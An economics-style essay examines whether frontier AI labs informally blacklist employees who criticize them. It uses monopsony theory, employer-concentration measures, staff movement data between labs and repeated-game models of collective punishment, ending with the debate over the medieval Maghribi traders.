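# Informal blacklisting and reputation networks in the frontier AI labor market

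## What informal blacklisting is and what it requires

Informal blacklisting happens when several employers refuse to hire someone for a reason other than ability to do the job, through conversation and private judgment, with no written list or explicit agreement. Some people who build advanced AI systems fear it in their industry, where a few companies do most of the leading work. For example, a researcher at one of those companies might publicly object to how it tested a model before release, leave a few months later, and apply to three competitors. She might get no reply from any of them, despite having good publications and friends at all three.

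Several AI companies may reject the same critic for different reasons. They may have agreed to keep her out, or a manager at one may have called her old boss and then mentioned the answer to a friend at another. Each company may have read her criticism and decided separately that hiring her would cause too much trouble, or they may simply have had better candidates. Nobody has so far documented a blacklist that the leading AI companies share, but an informal one would leave few written records, so the lack of a document is only weak evidence that no blacklist exists.

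Concern about informal blacklisting usually starts with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 4, 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from taking their concerns to anyone but the companies, and that ordinary whistleblower protections helped little because they focus on illegal activity. "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," they added, pointing to earlier cases in the industry.

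They did not say which forms. The commitments they asked for all concern how a company treats its own current and former staff. For example, they asked that a company not enforce agreements against criticism over risk, or retaliate by hindering a critic's vested economic benefits. None covers a company that refuses to hire someone who criticized a rival. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names, which is consistent with a fear of losing their jobs. Two who had already left OpenAI also withheld theirs, though they had no job there to lose. Worries about equity, a lawsuit or their next job application could explain that.

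Fear of blacklisting has not silenced everyone. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies. A month later, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they may say.

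### The labs and the jobs

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The clearest examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI research arm). A *critic* here means a current or former lab employee who objects to a lab's conduct, whether publicly, to regulators or strongly inside the company. A *whistleblower* is a critic who reports wrongdoing or danger.

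The labs are no longer small. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had roughly 4,500 in July, according to Palazzolo (2026). In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Palazzolo notes that many of OpenAI's technical staff came from Google, DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta. A hiring manager who wants a private opinion of a candidate will therefore often know someone who has worked with that candidate.

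Our researcher would not apply for most of those jobs. For most critics, four kinds of work are at stake. Capabilities researchers try to make models more powerful. Safety researchers study how models go wrong and how people can keep them under control. Policy staff deal with governments and work out the company's position on regulation, and engineers build and run the systems on which the other work depends. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) went through the labs' open roles in early March 2026 for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* and found that sales and related work was the largest category, at 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. Research accounted for 12% and 7%, respectively. They caution that a single listing may produce one hire, ten or none. So a lab can plan to hire thousands of people and still have rather few openings for researchers.

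The job market for safety researchers is narrower still. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough estimate of their number. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that estimate as about 373 full-time staff out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The total depends heavily on what counts as safety work. Even if it is off by a factor of two, the field has several hundred posts, on teams whose leaders quite possibly know each other, so a safety researcher who falls out with one lab has far fewer alternatives than an engineer, who can move to almost any software company.

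### Five explanations for the same silence

*Blacklisting*, in the general sense, means that several employers, acting on shared information or an agreement, refuse to hire a person for a reason other than ability to do the job. The classic form uses an actual list. Barrow, in *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (blacklists) regulations 2010*, describes how the Economic League, a now defunct British organization, built a database of union and political activists that employers could consult when vetting applicants. British law now forbids such lists but defines them narrowly. *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* (2010) prohibits compiling, using, selling or supplying a list of trade union members or activists that is meant to help employers discriminate against them in recruitment or at work. Complaining about a model's safety tests is not in itself union activity,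 and employers can share information by telephone without compiling a list, so the legal definition misses most of what AI researchers worry about.

*Informal blacklisting* requires only private conversations. Suppose a researcher at one lab applies to a second, and a manager there asks a former colleague at the first lab what she was like. The colleague says she is brilliant but will go to the press if she loses an argument. The manager drops her application and repeats the remark to a friend at a third lab, who also drops her application. The colleague's opinion is a *backchannel reference*, an opinion on a candidate that an employer seeks privately from someone the candidate did not name as a referee.

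With *independent avoidance*, each employer turns the critic down for its own reasons, without discussing her with the others. Managers at one lab read her article and expect her to write another about them. Lawyers at a second worry that her old employer will sue over confidential information, and the head of research at a third finds her tiresome.

The border between these last two is blurry. Information counts as shared here when it passes privately between employers or their staff, but not when each of them reads it in a newspaper. If three labs separately call the same former manager and all three then drop the candidate, that is informal blacklisting even though no lab knows what the others did, because one person's opinion led to all three rejections. The content of the opinion also matters. "Her experiments don't replicate" is a judgment of ability, and an employer who acts on it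 is using references as intended. "She is difficult" could mean almost anything, including that she raised a valid objection in a meeting.

A *no-poach agreement* is an agreement between employers not to recruit each other's staff. The Justice Department and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) extends the idea to agreements, including unwritten or even unspoken ones, not to hire or compete for current, former or potential workers. In the standard technology example, the Justice Department settled in 2010 with six companies, including Apple and Google, over promises not to "cold call" one another's employees (approach them with unsolicited offers). Apple kept Google on an internal "Do Not Call List", and Google kept a similar list.

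A no-poach agreement covers a company's whole workforce, whatever anyone has said, whereas a blacklist targets a particular person. An agreement that only bans cold calls would stop recruiters from approaching our researcher, but it wouldn't explain her empty inbox, because labs could still answer when she applies. An agreement not to hire would explain it. If labs agreed not to hire a single named critic, that agreement would also be a blacklist.

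The number of applicants is enough to explain *ordinary rejection*. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports about 254 applicants per opening in the general job market. Semafor reported that Deel, a payroll company, hired some 2,900 people in a year from 1.3 million applications, about 0.2%. A former frontier researcher has far better odds, but may still be rejected because a lab filled the post before advertising it, changed its plans, or wanted someone who had trained a different kind of model.

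### How much silence proves

The applicant sees only the outcome, and she could hear nothing from all three labs even if none of them held her criticism against her. Suppose each lab decides independently and would interview an equally good researcher with no history of criticism with probability *p*. The chance that such a researcher hears nothing from all three is (1 − *p*)³, which is 12.5% if *p* is 0.5 and about 34% if *p* is 0.3.

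A working blacklist would make the silence nearly certain. Three silences therefore multiply the odds of a blacklist relative to ordinary rejection by 1/(1 − *p*)³, which is 8 in the first case and roughly 3 in the second. An initial 5% probability of a blacklist would rise to about 30% or 13%, respectively. These inputs are invented, and assuming independence makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a gap in her record that puts off one lab will probably put off the others. She has some reason to suspect a blacklist, but is far from having proof.

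Worse, she can't use the calculation to tell a blacklist from independent avoidance. Silence is equally likely under both, so the odds between them stay the same no matter how many times she hears nothing back. To tell them apart, she would need to know how the decisions came about, including who called whom and what they told each other.

Even that can be disputed. In the 2010 case, the Justice Department alleged that senior executives had formed and managed the agreements. In a public statement reproduced in Search Engine Land's *Let The Cold Calling Begin*, Google said that "we decided" not to cold call employees at a few partner companies, to maintain good working relationships. The companies admitted no wrongdoing. An engineer who stopped getting recruiting calls could not have told whether the cause was an agreement between companies or one company's own policy.

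### Punishment inside the company

People often use "retaliation" for both punishment by a current employer and blacklisting, but the two require different things. A lab can dismiss an employee who criticizes it, pass her over for promotion or take her off a project without communicating with anyone else. Blacklisting begins when she looks for work elsewhere, and it requires other companies, which she may never have criticized, to act against her.

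Most safeguards address retaliation by a person's own employer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation toward people, generally employees, who report wrongdoing within an organization. Company promises are similarly limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's assurance that its employees can raise concerns about AI "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". That promise does not affect how a manager at another company treats a former Microsoft employee's application.

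The evidence also has to be sorted by whether the old employer or prospective employers caused the harm. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential material. The three contest their dismissals, according to Dent (2026) in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The dismissals bear on punishment inside a company and do not yet show whether rivals will hire the researchers. Figures for career harm can combine both kinds of harm. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) puts career harm at 43–57% of cases, but that range alone does not show whether the old employer or prospective ones caused it.

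### Four conditions

For informal blacklisting to do what critics fear, four things have to hold at once.

Informal blacklisting requires a market with few employers. A critic refused by three companies has only one left to try in a market of four, but 37 in a market of forty. A blacklist is also harder to sustain with more employers, because each one might hire a good researcher whom the rest have passed over. Economists study the underlying problem as *monopsony power*, an employer's power to worsen pay or conditions without losing all its workers, because they have few alternatives.

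Those employers must also have a reason to refuse. A lab loses out when it turns away a strong researcher, especially if she then joins a competitor, so the reason has to outweigh that loss. They might expect her to criticize her next employer as well, or want to stay on good terms with her last one. Without such a reason, every lab can hear about her criticism without it harming her prospects. It might even help her if a rival wants to hire someone who left over safety.

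Informal blacklisting also requires a channel that carries information about a person to other employers. An objection in an internal meeting reaches only the people in the room until one of them passes it on, perhaps as a referee, as the source of a backchannel reference, or in conversation with an investor who holds stakes in two labs. If nobody passes it on, the critic's next employer won't know about it. Any lab can look up a public critic, but if labs do no more than that, she faces independent avoidance, and breaking up private networks of referees would not help her.

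Finally, her *outside option*, the best job or other livelihood open to her if she leaves, must be poor enough that the labs' refusal to hire her hurts. A critic who would be happy at a university, a government institute or her own start-up loses little when the labs shut her out. If most critics have such alternatives, the labs could run a blacklist and still deter hardly anyone. How poor an option is depends on everything the person wants from work, including salary. Someone whose research requires access to the largest unreleased models may be unable to do it anywhere but a frontier lab, however well another employer pays.

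An employee deciding whether to speak up has to guess whether all four conditions hold, usually with no more information than the applicant who heard nothing back. If she guesses that they do, she may keep quiet even if no lab would have refused to hire her.

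## How few employers there are for frontier AI work

The number of employers a critic can turn to depends on which jobs she would accept. Someone who wants to train the largest models has perhaps half a dozen options, while someone willing to do machine learning for a bank or a hospital has thousands. Labor economists study this problem by asking how readily workers leave an employer that pays too little and how much of the hiring a few employers do.

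### How an employer can hold pay down

In a perfectly competitive labor market, a company that paid slightly less than the going rate would lose all its workers at once. Most real companies would lose only some of them. The *labor supply curve* facing a company shows how many people would work there at each level of pay. Its *elasticity*, *e*, is the percentage by which the company's workforce changes when the company changes its pay by 1% and everything else stays the same. If *e* is 2, a company that cuts pay by 10% loses 20% of its staff. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) defines monopsony power by this number and treats a company as having a meaningful amount of it when *e* is small, for example below 10.

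A lab that employs 100 researchers at $1 million each and has an *e* of 4 would have to raise pay by 0.25%, to $1,002,500, to attract one more researcher, which is 1% more staff. If it pays everyone the same, the new researcher would cost the lab her own salary plus a $2,500 raise for each of the other 100, or about $1.25 million. So the lab stops hiring once another researcher would add less than about $1.25 million in revenue, although it pays each researcher only about $1 million.

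Economists call the revenue that one more worker adds her *marginal product*, and the gap between that and her wage the *markdown*. If *w* is the wage and *L* the number of workers, one more worker costs *w* + *L*(d*w*/d*L*), which equals *w*(1 + 1/*e*). A profit-maximizing employer hires until this cost equals marginal product, so that

(marginal product − wage) / wage = 1/*e*.

In the example, the markdown is a quarter of the wage, so the wage is *e*/(1 + *e*) of marginal product, or 80%.

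Estimates of *e* vary widely. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies from many countries and kinds of work and found a median of 1.9, at which workers would receive about two-thirds of their marginal product. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a synthesis of earlier meta-analyses, gives a median of 1.4 for studies that directly measure how employment responds to wages. At that elasticity, workers would receive 58% of their marginal product, but the paper's more cautious estimate puts pay only about 12% below marginal product. The elasticity also depends on the period measured, since people need time to find other jobs. In one setting that Caldwell and colleagues describe, it was between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run.

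The monopsony model has also done badly in at least one recent test. *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages* (Faia, Lochner and Schoefer, 2026) studies Germany's introduction of a high minimum wage in 2015. Markdowns, the gaps between what workers produce and what they earn, shrank by only 0–25% of the amount the model predicts. Perhaps most of what economists measure as a markdown has a cause other than employer power, or perhaps they measure it badly. Either way, a measured markdown is weak evidence of employer power by itself.

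The definition of *e* doesn't include the number of employers. A company can have monopsony power in a market with hundreds of rivals if its workers rarely hear about other jobs, or if they like their current one for reasons besides money. Caldwell and colleagues think that differences in what workers want from a job are probably the largest source of such power. That seems plausible for frontier AI. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, top researchers weigh pay against access to computing power, a lab's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly. A safety researcher who trusts only one lab will put up with a lot from it, even if many others would hire her.

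### Employer power over highly paid staff

Employers can have monopsony power over even very well paid staff, because that power concerns the gap between pay and marginal product, which can be large even when pay is high. OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). If OpenAI's *e* were 4, an employee who cost it £2.3 million would be adding about £2.9 million.

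Employers in other skilled professions do seem to have the power to hold down pay. *Monopsony and Backloaded Compensation* (Rubens and Silveira, 2026) estimates that this monopsony power lowers the lifetime pay of US public accountants by 15%. The estimate separates monopsony power from a second effect, in which firms pay juniors less than they produce and seniors more, to give the juniors a reason to work hard and stay. Looking only at junior accountants' pay would therefore have overstated the firms' power. Estimates for AI labs need the same care, because much of the pay there comes as shares that employees receive over several years.

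Counteroffers are better evidence that the labs compete, because an employer makes them only if it believes the employee can leave. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) relayed reports that OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, along with $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop employees from joining SSI, the start-up of OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever.

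The bidding wars also show where the simple model fits badly. The lab in the example had to give everyone a raise to hire one more person, but a lab that negotiates with each researcher separately can pay a newcomer more without raising anyone else's pay. Her pay then depends mostly on what she could get elsewhere, which a blacklist would reduce. So the bidding wars are weak evidence of a critic's bargaining position, since she may have no rival offers even if her colleagues have three each.

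### Counting employers

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, or HHI, is the standard measure of how far a few employers dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each employer's percentage share of hiring. A market with one employer scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred employers with equal shares scores 100.

In a hypothetical market, five labs do all the hiring, with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%. The HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. Dividing 10,000 by that figure gives 4.4, the number of equal-sized employers that would produce the same score. US antitrust agencies used to call a market highly concentrated above 2,500, but their 2023 merger guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800, so this market would now count as highly concentrated.

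If the researchers at those labs would also consider jobs at many other companies, the five labs might do only 40% of the hiring in this wider market. Their shares would then be 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4%, and the squares of those shares would add up to 144 + 100 + 64 + 36 + 16 = 360. If sixty small employers with 1% each did the rest, the total would be 420, which is too low for the market to count as concentrated, even though the labs themselves have not changed.

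The narrow market is about right for someone whose work requires the largest training runs, and the wide one for an engineer who can build data systems anywhere. Safety research falls somewhere between. Olson's rough count gave 373 safety staff at four labs, with about 200 at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. The HHI is therefore roughly 3,900 or more, however the remainder is split between Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If universities, nonprofits and government institutes together employed another 373 people in small groups, each lab's share would halve and the HHI would drop to about 1,000. These figures describe existing staff, and openings may be distributed differently. How many employers a safety researcher can choose from also depends largely on whether jobs outside the labs would let them do the work they care about.

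A simple model connects the HHI to the markdown. If companies compete only through how many people they hire, each one's *e* equals the market-wide elasticity of labor supply divided by the company's market share. With a market-wide elasticity of 1, the lab with 30% of the narrow market has an *e* of 3.3 and a markdown of 30% of the wage. In the wide market, the same lab has a 12% share and a markdown of 12%. Using the same elasticity for both markets overstates the difference, because people can leave frontier training for other machine learning work more easily than they can leave machine learning altogether, so the market-wide elasticity is higher in the narrow market. Caldwell and colleagues note that the model also has critics among economists who study competition between firms.

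### Concentration and pay in other occupations

*Labor Market Concentration* (Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum, 2022) measured concentration using 2010–2013 advertisements from CareerBuilder.com, the largest US job board. It treated each occupation in each commuting zone (a cluster of counties that people travel between for work) as a separate market, for a total of more than 8,000. The average Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, was 3,157, equivalent to 3.2 employers with equal market shares. Posted pay was about 5% lower in a market at the 75th percentile of concentration than in one at the 25th.

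That comparison could mislead. In a town whose main industry is failing, the number of employers and the productivity of workers may fall together, and the lower productivity may be what reduces pay. To avoid this problem, the three economists predicted each market's concentration from the number of employers advertising for the same occupation elsewhere in the country, which local troubles should not affect. With this method, the drop in pay was 17%. They concede that the method may not remove the problem entirely, but the effect remains even if its assumptions are fairly far off. Only about a fifth of the advertisements stated a salary, though, and the 26 occupations include nurses, accountants and truck drivers but no AI researchers or software developers.

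A high average concentration can also overstate how many people work in concentrated markets. *Concentration in US Labor Markets* (Azar, Marinescu and colleagues, 2020) found that 60% of US labor markets had an HHI above 2,500, but those markets, most of them small, accounted for only 20% of employment. Frontier labs cluster in and around San Francisco and London, where an ordinary programmer has plenty of potential employers, so the concentration in frontier AI work comes from the specialty rather than the location.

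*Employer Concentration and Outside Options* (Schubert, Stansbury and Taska, 2022) is the most useful study here because it considers workers' ability to change occupation. It used 16 million resumes to see which occupations people move between, and examined wages in more than 100,000 local labor markets over 2011–2019. Moving from the median level of employer concentration to the 95th percentile lowered wages by 2.6% on average. The reduction was 7.3% for the quarter of occupations that people find hardest to leave, such as nursing, and close to zero for the quarter they leave most easily, such as bank telling. The paper also found that studies that ignore other occupations exaggerate the effect of concentration by about half.

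By analogy, concentration among the labs should matter little to engineers with general skills and more to people whose expertise is worth much less elsewhere. A specialist in testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities might be in the same position as the nurse. This is an extrapolation, since none of these studies examines AI researchers separately.

Even the largest of these effects is small compared with what critics fear, and few people earning £2.3 million would keep quiet to avoid a 7% pay cut. But the studies average over workers whom other employers would gladly hire. Someone whom every lab refuses to hire loses the whole difference between a lab salary and the best pay she can get elsewhere, and her loss would barely change the market average.

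### Who moves where

Many frontier staff move between rivals. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's finding that, of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

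Three companies therefore took 60% of the leavers. The squares of their shares add up to 1,262, which is a minimum HHI for the destinations of people leaving DeepMind, because counting other destinations would raise it. That lies between the 360 and the 2,250 of the invented example, which seems about right for a group that includes both specialists and generalists. A DeepMind researcher refused by those three companies would lose the most popular destinations, but 40% of those who left went elsewhere.

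Hiring in Europe used to be much more concentrated. DeepMind did 49% of the region's hiring for research and advanced engineering jobs in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26 (Zeki counts the Middle East and Africa as part of the region). DeepMind's contribution to the region's HHI fell from 2,401 points to 346. Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained the most share, and Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also gained some. A researcher in London who fell out with DeepMind in 2022 had far fewer other employers to turn to than she would now.

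The labs are also growing quickly. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The most recent ratios are higher at Anthropic (22) and OpenAI (5.7). Total staff has grown more slowly. Anthropic went from roughly 5,000 people in June, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, to about 5,300 at the end of September, according to EconoTimes.

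In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. An unhappy OpenAI engineer could follow many colleagues to Anthropic, but there were fewer examples of moves in the other direction, possibly because fewer people wanted to leave Anthropic. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

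The best-known researchers seem able to work at any lab they choose. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic on May 19, 2026, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese report on departures from Google. A month later Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, less than two years after Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back. Within days the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two more researchers from the AlphaFold protein project soon followed. Axios counted these as real defections between labs and listed other moves that month, including Barret Zoph's second departure from OpenAI.

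Some researchers start their own companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had already started Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. New companies like these give the people they hire more employers to choose from. But hardly any critic could raise a billion dollars, and a famous researcher's freedom to leave is little evidence that a policy analyst in her third year has the same freedom.

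These figures show that rivals readily hire each other's staff. They do not separate people who had criticized their employer from people who simply wanted more money, so it is unclear whether rivals also readily hire critics.

### What slows a move

In Britain, a *noncompete clause* can keep a researcher out of the market even if no one objects to her. The clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. DeepMind reportedly holds some AI researchers to clauses of six to twelve months and pays their normal salary while they wait, according to Nolan's 2025 article. The researcher loses no income, but OpenAI nearly doubles its research staff in a year at the growth rate Zeki reports, so the job she wanted may well be filled before she can take it. If she doesn't hear from rivals during those months, the reason could also have nothing to do with her opinions.

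California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids almost all noncompetes. An engineer in San Francisco can leave one lab on Friday and start at another on Monday, provided she takes no trade secrets. A critic there can at least find out quickly whether rivals will hire her, while a critic in London may have to resign and wait out a year-long noncompete first.

Equity discourages people from leaving their employers in both places. Companies usually grant shares that *vest*, meaning that the employee earns them in stages, often over four years. If a researcher receives a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years and leaves after 18 months, she gives up $2.5 million. A rival may compensate her, but it will be most willing to do so if it badly wants to hire her. The sums can be larger when people expect a company's value to rise, and in June 2026 Axios described the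 coming stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI as an advantage in recruiting.

In the monopsony model, unvested equity temporarily lowers *e*, because a modest raise elsewhere no longer persuades people to leave. This gives a lab a hold over its own staff without any other company's help. An employee might keep quiet until her shares vest without ever thinking about blacklisting.

### The cost of losing a few employers

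To estimate how much it hurts a critic if only some of the labs refuse her, suppose five labs might hire her and each has an independent 30% chance of making an offer. The probability of at least one offer from *n* employers, each with chance *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares this starting point with two worse cases.

| Situation | At least one offer | At least two offers |
|---|---|---|
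| Five labs, 30% chance at each | 83% | 47% |
| Three labs, 30% chance at each | 66% | 22% |
| Five labs, 15% chance at each | 56% | 16% |

If two labs refuse to hire her, her chance of getting a job falls by 17 percentage points. If all five become half as likely to hire her, it falls by 27. Slight reluctance at every lab can therefore hurt her more than outright refusal at two, and it doesn't require the labs to agree on anything. Her bargaining position suffers even more than her chance of a job, because she needs two offers to play one lab off against another.

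As before, the labs' decisions are unlikely to be fully independent, so a complete shutout is more likely than the table implies.

A researcher whom every frontier lab refuses can still find work elsewhere. If twenty employers outside the labs each have a 10% chance of making her an offer, she has an 88% chance of getting at least one. With three such employers, which may be closer to the truth for some safety researchers, the chance is 27%.

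A researcher can also lose money without leaving her job. In the bargaining model of Schubert and colleagues, a worker's wage is β times what she produces plus (1 − β) times her outside option, which is the income she could expect if she quit. Her bargaining power, β, is between 0 and 1. If she quits, her chance of an offer from each other employer equals that employer's share of vacancies, and if she gets no offer, she falls back on a lower income.

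Suppose she works at the lab with 30% of hiring in the earlier example. Every lab pays $1 million, her fallback is $300,000, she produces $1.21 million and β is one half. Her outside option is 0.7 × $1 million + 0.3 × $300,000, or $790,000, and her wage is $1 million. If the labs with 25% and 20% of hiring would refuse her, her chance of an offer falls from 70% to 25%, her outside option to $475,000 and her wage to about $840,000. Her wage falls only if her employer knows that those labs would refuse her. Her employer then keeps the $160,000 or so that she loses each year, while the two labs gain nothing and go without a researcher they might have wanted.

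## When a lab has reason to refuse a rival's critic

A lab practices *independent avoidance* when it turns a critic down because it expects hiring her to do it more harm than good. It practices *collective punishment* when it would gain by hiring her but turns her down to uphold a shared norm against hiring one another's critics. Unlike independent avoidance, which a lab can practice alone, collective punishment fails unless most labs take part and can tell when one of them hasn't.

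### Refusing her for the lab's own sake

Let *A* be how much more the critic would be worth to the lab than the next best applicant, after pay, over the whole time she is likely to stay. Let *q* be the extra probability, compared with that other applicant, that she will leak documents or attack the lab in public, and let *D* be the damage if she does. A lab that considers only its own interests refuses her when

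*qD* > *A*.

The comparison with the other applicant matters because an engineer who has never complained about anything can still hand a document to a reporter.

Suppose the lab thinks a critic is 5 percentage points more likely than the runner-up to cause a scandal that would cost it $40 million. The extra expected cost of hiring her is $2 million. The lab would still hire her if she were a star worth $30 million more than the runner-up, but not if she were a replaceable researcher worth $500,000 more. It would reject the star only if it put the extra risk above 75 percentage points, but it would reject the replaceable researcher at anything above 1.25 points. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within a percentage point, so a vague feeling that the replaceable researcher might cause trouble is enough for the lab to reject her.

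The star might do more damage, since she would know more secrets and reporters would be more willing to listen to her. But even if a scandal involving her would cost the lab $200 million, it should still hire her unless it thinks doing so would raise the chance of one by more than 15 percentage points.

The damage also depends on what there is to reveal. Someone who reports broken safety promises can do less harm to a lab that keeps its own. If the lab's managers think she had good reason to speak out at her last job, and that they won't give her a similar reason, they should put *q* close to zero.

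A hiring manager may be too cautious and turn down a critic the lab should want. If the critic does excellent work, the whole lab benefits, but if she causes a public controversy, her colleagues will remember which manager hired her.

### Refusing her to keep up a norm

A lab that refuses to hire a rival's critic does little to keep its own staff quiet, because they worry about how other labs would treat them. It therefore gives up good hires for its rivals' benefit, and benefits in return only if those rivals refuse its own critics.

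Economists would treat this as a *repeated game*, in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can respond to what the others did before. In a simple version, every lab follows a norm of refusing the others' critics, but if the labs catch one hiring a critic, they all go back to hiring whomever they like. Let *b* be the norm's yearly value to a lab, after subtracting the value of the good hires it gives up. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a dollar a year from now. The norm's future is then worth *δb* + *δ*²*b* + ... = *δb*/(1 − *δ*).

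A lab that hires the critic makes a one-time gain *G*, equal to *A* − *qD*. With probability *d*, the others catch it and it loses the norm's future value. So it refuses her only if

*G* ≤ *d* × *δb*/(1 − *δ*).

If the norm is worth $2 million a year and *δ* is 0.8, its future is worth $8 million. With a 90% chance of being caught, a lab will give up any hire worth up to $7.2 million. The table applies this limit to three critics, each with the same $2 million expected cost as before.

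| Critic | Advantage over the runner-up | Net gain from hiring her | Lab acting alone | Lab under the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | $30 million | $28 million | Hires | Hires |
| Strong | $5 million | $3 million | Hires | Refuses |
| Replaceable | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million | Refuses | Refuses |

The norm changes the result only for the strong researcher. A lab would break it to hire the star, and would reject the replaceable researcher even without it. The norm would also hurt a replaceable critic whom no lab considers risky. If *q* is zero, hiring her brings a gain of $500,000, so a lab acting alone would hire her, but the norm would prevent it.

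The limit depends heavily on *d* and *δ*. If the critic objected only in internal meetings, other labs might have a 20% chance of noticing that a rival had hired a critic. The limit would then drop to $1.6 million, and the strong researcher would get her job. If the labs cared less about later years, with *δ* at 0.5, the limit would drop to $1.8 million. Axios reported in June 2026 that many in the industry expect models to start improving themselves soon. Executives who believe that have little reason to give up a good researcher now for quieter staff in 2030.

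The threat to abandon the norm is credible, because each lab would then hire the best people it could get. But the other labs might prefer to tolerate one defector. In the earlier example of five labs that each had a 30% chance of making an offer, a critic had an 83% chance of getting at least one offer. If four labs refuse her and one doesn't, her chance is 30%, which is still low enough to deter people from criticizing their employers. The one open lab could choose among all the critics while its rivals' refusals continued to deter its own staff. Every lab would like to be in that position, which makes the norm harder to maintain.

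### Merchants, strangers and diamond dealers

Economists often illustrate collective punishment with the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the western part of the Muslim world who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Cairo might send goods to an agent in Palermo to sell. The merchant couldn't watch the sale, so the agent could report a low price and keep the difference. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders dealt with this problem by forming a *coalition*. Members hired only other members as agents, shared news about agents' conduct, and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later traded as a merchant himself, his agents could cheat him without damaging their reputations.

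In Greif's model, merchants refuse to hire a cheat, even one who has never harmed them, because an honest agent is cheaper. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose an agent can steal goods worth 100 coins, after which nobody will ever hire him again. He values income from each trip at 90% of that from the trip before. If he has a good name, he can always find another merchant when a job ends, so a wage of 10 coins a trip is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 coins to him over his career, just enough to keep him honest.

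An agent with a bad name has only his present job to lose. If that job has a 20% chance of ending after each trip, a wage of *w* is worth *w*/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) to him, so the merchant must pay 28 coins to keep him honest. If jobs rarely ended, the difference would be much smaller. With a 2% chance, the merchant would have to pay about 12 coins.

No merchant in this model makes a sacrifice, so the two routes to refusal are less distinct than they first seemed. If every lab expects the others to refuse a critic, each may conclude that she has no reputation left to protect and is more likely to speak out again. Each lab then has its own reason to refuse her, without any agreement between them. The opposite expectation is just as stable. If everyone expects critics to find work easily, a critic has as much to lose as anyone else, and labs have no special reason to avoid her.

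Historians disagree about whether the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, argued that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition. The traders' letters describe formal partnerships and disputes that went to Jewish courts, Muslim judges or the sultan. The traders also did business with outsiders.

Greif (2012) replied in *The Maghribi traders* that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He had denied only that courts did much to keep distant agents honest. By his count, the scholarship his critics cite contains just four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts.

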